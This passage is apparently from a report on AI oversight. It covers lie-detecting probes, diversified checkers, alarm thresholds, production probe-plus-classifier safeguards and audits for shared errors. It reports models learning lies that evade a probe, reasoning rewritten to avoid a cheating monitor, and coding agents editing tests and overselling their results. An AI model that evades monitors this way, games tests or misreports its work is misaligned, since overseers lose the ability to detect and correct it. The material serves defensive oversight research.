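On these scores, lying indiscriminately pays only if the probe is poor. If the probe catches a share $t$ of lies, the average score for a lie is

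$$2(1-t)-t=2-3t,$$

which exceeds the score for the truth only when $t$ is below one third. Yet some models lied in more than 85% of their replies after training with a probe that caught nearly 70% of lies, where indiscriminate lying would score about −0.1. They had learned to tell the kind of lie that the probe misses.

Three conditions made the difference:

| Condition | Models became mostly honest | Models mostly told lies that the probe missed |
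|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy, when models learned from their own replies | It caught 95% of lies, and 8% of replies were lies | It caught 57% of lies, and 93% of replies were lies |
| Source of the replies | Fixed pairs of replies, with lies in under 25% of answers at realistic detection rates | Replies that the model generated during training, with a probe that caught less than about 70% |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a probe that caught about 70% | Strong penalty, with lies falling towards zero | Weak penalty, with undetected lies in about 90% of replies |

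Generating replies during training lets a model try different lies and learn which ones score well. With fixed pairs, it sees only one lie for each question, so it has less chance to find lies the probe misses. The penalty matters because the starting model was already fairly honest.

Better reward models could undo some of the honesty gained from an accurate probe. The models that generated their own replies learned from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict the raters' scores. Cundy and Gleave suggest that an accurate probe let so few lies through that the reward model did not learn how well those lies scored. When they used a more powerful reward model, lying generally increased at the same detection rate.

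The probe read the activations of the frozen original model as that model processed the trained model's replies. The trained model couldn't escape detection by changing its own activations, so it changed how it worded its lies. Freezing the network that a probe reads is therefore not enough if the probe's output affects training. Even so, many of the undetected lies still scored higher than honest replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms.

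Written reasoning can adapt in a similar way. Cundy and Gleave cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model when a monitor detected a plan to cheat in its reasoning. The reasoning changed until it no longer triggered the monitor.

Cundy and Gleave used one dataset, models with at most 8 billion parameters, and lies that the prompt itself contradicted, so the thresholds may differ in other settings. They recommend training on fixed replies, with a probe that catches more than 90% of lies and a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model. They also recommend a separate monitor that is not used in training, but they did not test one.

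### Keeping data, information or a whole view separate

Fitting a probe on separate data prevents it from learning the quirks of the model's training examples. Cundy and Gleave did this with about 3,250 expert labels, which they couldn't use for anything else. They didn't compare accuracy with and without the split, so we don't know how much it reduces accuracy. Only about 300 of those labels were available for setting the probe's threshold, so they could set it only roughly. Separate data also didn't stop models from adapting to the probe, and in Gorbett and colleagues' test it barely lowered the correlation between two probes' errors.

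Giving the views different information does more to keep them apart. Text, speech and printed words carry the same content, so a jointly trained model is likely to answer them the same way. A checker that sees a program's change history can still object to a report that omits an edit, even if the checker and the report come from the same model. Blum and Mitchell's web pages are an early example of views with different information, but none of the training experiments above compares such views with views that have the same information.

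A view with less information will usually be less accurate. Suppose an agent's report is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no items. A checker with the same information is also wrong on 100, and their errors have a correlation of 0.7. A checker with only the history of changes is wrong on 200, with a correlation of 0.1:

| Checker | Flags | Report's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Same information | 54 | 27 |
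| History of changes only | 236 | 68 |

The less accurate checker exposes two and a half times as many errors, but it raises more than four times as many flags.

A developer can also hold a whole view out of training by never training the model on it or using its verdicts as a reward. The text-only runs in *Multimodal View Training*, which left out speech and images, show roughly what happens. Disagreement between the views rose from 1.10 to 1.46 on the 1,000 replacement answers. The separation was incomplete because the views share weights, and some of the new answers also appeared in the speech view.

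Holding views out lowers accuracy when the training is correct. On the questions about authors, the image view scored 23 percentage points lower than after training on all three views, and even the text view scored 15 points lower. Many disagreements would then be false alarms, because the text view had learned something true that the image view had missed. The developer also has to avoid using the held-out view to choose between models. Training 20 versions and keeping the one a monitor flags least would favour a version whose errors the monitor can't detect.

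### Training predictors to differ

Two methods from 2022 train predictors to disagree, with the aim of preventing image and text classifiers from relying on shortcuts. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can label them all correctly by recognising the background. We can't tell from the labels whether it has learned to recognise the animals or the background.

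*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) addresses this with DivDis, a method that gives one network several outputs, or *heads*. Every head has to fit the labelled photographs. On unlabelled photographs that mix animals and backgrounds differently, training pushes the mutual information between the heads' predictions towards zero. Training the heads to give opposite answers wouldn't work, because a head that reverses another's answers can rely on the same feature. A person then labels a few photographs on which the heads disagree, and DivDis keeps the head that is most accurate on them.

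Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs in which every training example showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. They scored each method by its accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately. Choosing the better of the separate networks with the same kind of labels raised that to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from making the heads differ. The method can also lower accuracy. On photographs of faces, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for another method, when both had the extra labels that the other method needs for tuning.

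DivDis heads are competing explanations, so they can't both be assumed reliable. If one head is always right and the other's verdicts are independent of it, the second head's verdicts carry no information about the truth. Co-training instead needs two informative views that make independent errors. An overseer comparing DivDis heads would often see them disagree, but would still need outside labels to know which to trust.

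Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained the predictors one after the other, in a method called D-BAT. The second model has to fit the labelled data while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data. If the models give "yes" probabilities of $p_1$ and $p_2$ on an unlabelled item, the penalty is

$$A=-\ln\big[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big].$$

When both give 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. When one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.20.

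D-BAT raised accuracy in detecting tumours from 80.3% to 93.1% on tissue images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, when it was trained with unlabelled images from that hospital. With unlabelled images from a different hospital, it reached 88.8%. It made almost no difference on photographs of household and office objects. A group of four models trained with D-BAT to recognise five kinds of object was slightly less accurate on familiar data than with ordinary training (91.2% compared with 92%), but it was much less confident about unfamiliar images, which is useful for flagging them. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if labelled and unlabelled data are easy to tell apart, because the second model can then disagree on the unlabelled data without learning a new way to recognise anything.

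Later tests showed that the choice of unlabelled data is critical. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the shortcut was right on the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when the shortcut was never right, and DivDis worked best when it was right half the time. At other rates, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. Using the second-best network design or pretraining method instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two predictors didn't meaningfully improve it.

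In the coding example, a checker might learn the shortcut of trusting a passing test log. The log is right for 85% of the 200 repairs, which is far from the best conditions for either method. The developer could look for a batch with more edited tests, but finding those edits is the checker's job. Benoit and colleagues also assumed that someone could always pick the best predictor afterwards, so their results are better than an overseer with few labels could expect.

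### Tying one view to an outside check

A developer can give one view a source of truth that the other can't influence. For the coding agent, the developer could store the original tests where the agent can't edit them, run the agent's code against them, and train a separate checker to predict the results. The developer wouldn't use the agent's report to train the checker or the checker's verdicts to train the agent. If the agent edits a test and reports success, the stored test still fails, so the checker learns to reject that kind of repair.

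The evidence for this is indirect. DivDis needed outside labels to choose between its heads, and Cundy and Gleave's models were more honest when the probe was more accurate. Neither experiment ran code as a check, so they don't show how much separating the views would reduce accuracy. Running the tests also takes time, and a checker that learns from their results will miss what the tests miss.

Those gaps become a shared error if the developer also trains the agent on the same tests. An agent rewarded for passing tests of 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 can learn to write the doubling function from Roger and colleagues' example, and a checker trained on the same results can learn to accept it. The developer could keep some tests for the checker alone. A test of 2 + 3 would be enough to expose the doubling function, which returns 4 instead of 5.

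## What should an overseer do when views disagree?

Even if training has kept two views separate, a disagreement between them only raises the chance that something is wrong. The size of the increase depends on how often honest work produces the same kind of disagreement and how rare dishonest work is.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose one report in 1,000 is deceptive, and comparing two views flags 80% of deceptive reports and 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 reports, the comparison would flag 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 1.6% of the 5,075 flagged reports would be deceptive.

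Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{honest})}.$$

The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is 0.80/0.05 = 16, so the flag raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:62.

The base rate depends on what the overseer counts as a bad report. Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8% of coding sessions, and at that rate the same flag would be right 23% of the time. Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim and found that 37% of reports contained one, so the flag would be right 90% of the time.

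Suppose the overseer now adds a second flag with the same hit and false-alarm rates, and acts only when both go off:

| Rule | Deceptive reports caught | Honest reports flagged | Chance that a flagged report is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Two flags, independent | 64 | 250 | 20% |
| Two flags, false alarms correlated at 0.5 | 64 | 2,622 | 2.4% |

In the last row, the hits are still independent, but both flags go off on 2.6% of honest reports instead of 0.25%, calculated with the same formula that gives false agreement. The second flag then multiplies the odds by only 1.5 instead of 16, and requiring both flags loses 16 of the 80 catches. This could happen if a probe and a fresh context both flag any edited test, including legitimate edits.

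*Agentic Security* (2026) describes this problem in AI tools that look for security holes. If the second stage uses the same model as the first with a different prompt, the paper calls the pair "one detector with extra latency". It recommends that the second stage use a model from a different provider, a different kind of evidence, or a rule-based check of something the first model can't fake.

### Choosing a threshold

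Whether a 1.6% chance of deception justifies a review depends on the costs. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. If a case has a probability $p$ of being bad, ignoring it costs $pC_M$ on average and flagging it costs $(1-p)C_F$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives a customer-service example in which an error that reaches a customer costs \$50 and having a senior agent review a correct draft costs \$0.42. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8%, so a flag that is right 1.6% of the time would be worth following up. If each review also cost \$50, the threshold would be 50%, and none of the three rules in the table would justify a review.

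The best way to combine monitors also depends on the base rate of errors. When the paper assumed that 2% of drafts contained errors, the cheapest option was a single monitor that read the model's internal features. At 20%, it was cheaper to flag a draft if either that monitor or a simple heuristic indicated an error. These costs and error rates are assumptions, so an operator would have to substitute measured ones.

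An overseer can tolerate more false alarms when a mistaken response does less harm. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested what happens when a monitor inserts a low-confidence marker into a model's reasoning. If the model is also told to rethink, the monitor can be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve accuracy overall. Without that instruction, false alarms can still do harm. When the reasoning was sound, 93.8% of Phi-4's answers stayed right with a high-confidence marker, but only 75.7% did with a low-confidence one. The drop in Qwen was smaller, from 92.6% to 89.1%.

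The number of reviewers often limits how many reports can be read. If they can read 500 of the 100,000 reports, 500 random picks from those with one flag would include about 8 deceptive ones. Requiring two independent flags would leave 314 reports, so the reviewers could read them all and find 64 deceptive ones. If the false alarms were correlated at 0.5, they would find about 12 in 500 random picks. Reading the highest-scoring reports first should find more than picking at random, provided the detector ranks the flagged reports well.

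### Why AUROC doesn't settle the threshold

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise too many alarms to be usable. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC but catch few cases at a usable threshold, as one of the probes in *AgentDecept* did.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a more extreme case. His probes read an agent's activations after it had opened a tool result containing malicious instructions, and predicted whether it would carry them out. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of safe cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent attempted something unsafe. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 19% and 20% on the test cases. The test was small, with slightly fewer than the 40 unsafe cases Gao had required in advance.

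A monitor with a lower AUROC can be a better alarm. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. An overseer should therefore ask for the catch rate at an acceptable false-alarm rate, or the false-alarm rate at a required catch rate. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports the latter for probes that detect mistaken tool calls. When set to catch 90% of the mistakes, the probes raised false alarms on about 34% of correct calls in models with 70 billion parameters, and on 50–60% in models with about 8 billion.

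Agents add another difficulty because a monitor may check one task many times. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, a safe task with ten checks has about a 40% chance of raising at least one alarm. If the checks are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how they are related. The overseer has to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate per task, since reviewers spend their time on whole tasks.

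### Safeguards that combine a probe with a second classifier

AI companies already use probes to decide which cases need a more resource-intensive check. Most published figures are about users who seek dangerous help rather than models that deceive, but the problem of rare cases and false alarms is the same.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has two stages:

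1. A linear probe reads Claude's activations throughout every exchange.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

Anthropic ran the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it escalates an exchange instead of refusing it. The article reports that the system adds about 1% to computing, compared with 23.7% for the first version. In 198,000 attempts to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability.

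Cunningham and colleagues also compared detectors' scores on attempted attacks. Scores from the probe and the external classifier were less correlated than scores from two external classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks than combining two classifiers. These results support choosing a second view with different grounding. But because the comparison used attempted attacks, it is weak evidence about whether the probe and the classifier share false alarms, which matter most when attacks are rare.

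Google DeepMind's design uses the probe's score alone when it is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this design on requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. At another setting, the combination beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The research informed probes that Google has since deployed.

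Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts at 50, the miss rate at 5, and the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions at 2. Because the weights apply to rates, they already allow for attacks being rare. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, weights of 50 and 5 would mean that one miss counts as much as 100 false alarms. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of short harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42% of attacks that Gemini had disguised as part of a story.

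In both companies' systems, a case that the probe scores as clearly harmless never reaches the second classifier. The second classifier removes false alarms with little extra compute but can't catch what the probe missed, so the probe's threshold for passing cases on has to be low.

A probe can also work without a second stage. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for Reflection AI's model Beam. At one threshold, it caught 94% of harmful test sessions and flagged 5.4% of harmless ones. At a stricter threshold, it caught 80% and flagged 1.0%. With 64 users at once, the probe reduced the model's output speed by 4.8%, or by 0.6% when the probe had its own graphics processor.

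Its false-alarm rate depended heavily on the kind of work. The looser threshold flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from SWE-chat, but 19% of a small set of harmless sessions from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. A developer can't assume that a published false-alarm rate will hold for different users.

OpenAI applies a similar approach to misaligned behaviour by its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them, an automated investigation and a human response.

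### Which response suits which disagreement

An overseer can respond to a flag by consulting a view with different grounding, running an outside check, asking a person, or holding back the agent's action. For the coding agent, the choice depends on what the disagreement leaves unsettled:

| Disagreement | First response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The report says all tests pass, but the version history shows an edited test | Run the developer's original test | The result doesn't depend on the agent's edit |
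| The original test fails, but the agent says it was out of date | Ask the developer | Only a person can decide what the program should do |
| A probe flags the report, and no other view objects | Show the history of changes to a model in a fresh context | A lone flag is often a false alarm, and another probe might repeat it |
| The agent explains the bug differently each time | Ask it to rethink, then test its explanation by running the code | Unstable answers suggest uncertainty more than concealment |
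| The agent's reasoning mentions hiding the edit, and it is about to release the code | Hold the release and ask a person | The release could do harm before anyone finishes checking |

If an outside check is easy to run, the overseer can run it without waiting for a disagreement. In the earlier example of 200 repairs, the agent edited tests in 50, and 20 of those edits were legitimate. Running the original tests on all 50 would separate the 30 failed repairs from the 20 good ones, leaving the developer 30 cases to read instead of 50.

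Delaying an action makes most sense when the action is hard to reverse. Suppose a delay costs \$5 and wrongly deleting a database costs \$10,000. The threshold formula then gives 0.05%, so the overseer should delay any deletion whose chance of being wrong is higher than that. If one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, the overseer should hold every deletion for a check, even when all the views agree.

Sometimes no single action looks worth holding. Editing a test and reporting that the tests pass can each be legitimate, but doing both may mislead the developer. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt the safety system to monitor whole sequences of actions.

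### Auditing two views for shared errors

To find out how many bad cases both views missed, an overseer needs a labelled sample that includes cases nobody flagged:

1. Draw tasks at random, and count each task once, however many checks it went through.
2. Label each one with an outside check, or ask a person who can't see the views' verdicts.
3. Separate the honest cases from the deceptive ones. In each group, find the share that the first view gets wrong ($p_1$), the share that the second gets wrong ($p_2$) and the share that both get wrong ($p_{12}$).
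4. Calculate the error correlation ρ for each group by putting these shares into the false-agreement formula, with $p_{12}$ as FA, and solving for ρ.

An overseer can measure the correlation between false alarms in the honest group and the correlation between misses in the deceptive group. The two can differ, so a single figure for all cases could hide a problem.

A few hundred labels are enough to estimate the correlation ρ between two views' false alarms. If each view flags 5% of honest cases, both views would wrongly flag about one of 400 honest cases if their errors were independent, and about ten if ρ were 0.5. The standard error on ρ would be at most about 0.1 in either case.

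Misses are much harder to measure because the overseer first has to find deceptive cases. If each view misses 20% of them, a standard error of about 0.1 takes roughly 100 deceptive cases:

| Share of cases that are deceptive | Random cases to label |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 |

At the lowest rate, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no deceptive cases at all.

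Labelling more of the flagged cases, and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling, makes the estimate of false alarms more precise. It does little to improve the estimate of shared misses, because neither view flagged them. Among 100,000 reports with 100 deceptive ones, both views would miss the same 4 if their misses were independent, and the same 12 if the correlation between their misses (ρ) were 0.5. These would be among more than 90,000 reports that neither view flagged, and labelling a random 5,000 of those unflagged reports would find fewer than one shared miss on average.

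A developer can get around this by creating deceptive cases. One way is to use Ghosh's impossible programming tasks, where any passing run must have cheated, so the developer only needs to check whether the run's report admits it. A hundred reports that hide a cheat would give a usable estimate of shared misses if they resemble the ones that arise in ordinary work. Random samples of real traffic can help test whether they do. OpenAI uses both simulated attacks and audits of its current internal traffic.

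The audit should also check the threshold. One simple method is to set it at the highest score among $m$ honest cases. To be 95% confident that the threshold will flag no more than a share $\alpha$ of new honest cases, the overseer needs

$$m\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

Gao calculates that setting a threshold with a 5% limit on false alarms takes 59 independent honest cases. The same formula gives 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for 0.1%. In his experiment with a web-browsing agent, he had only 23 independent cases, so he set no threshold. One text classifier that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of the 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.12%. These calculations assume that future cases resemble the sample, so a developer has to repeat the audit when the model or its users change.

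The few real deceptive cases that an audit finds are also valuable for training probes. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested spam and dishonesty probes trained on one to ten positive examples. On average, combining those examples with many negative ones worked better than using equal numbers of each. The developer then needs new cases for the next audit, because a probe's score on its own training examples would overstate its accuracy.
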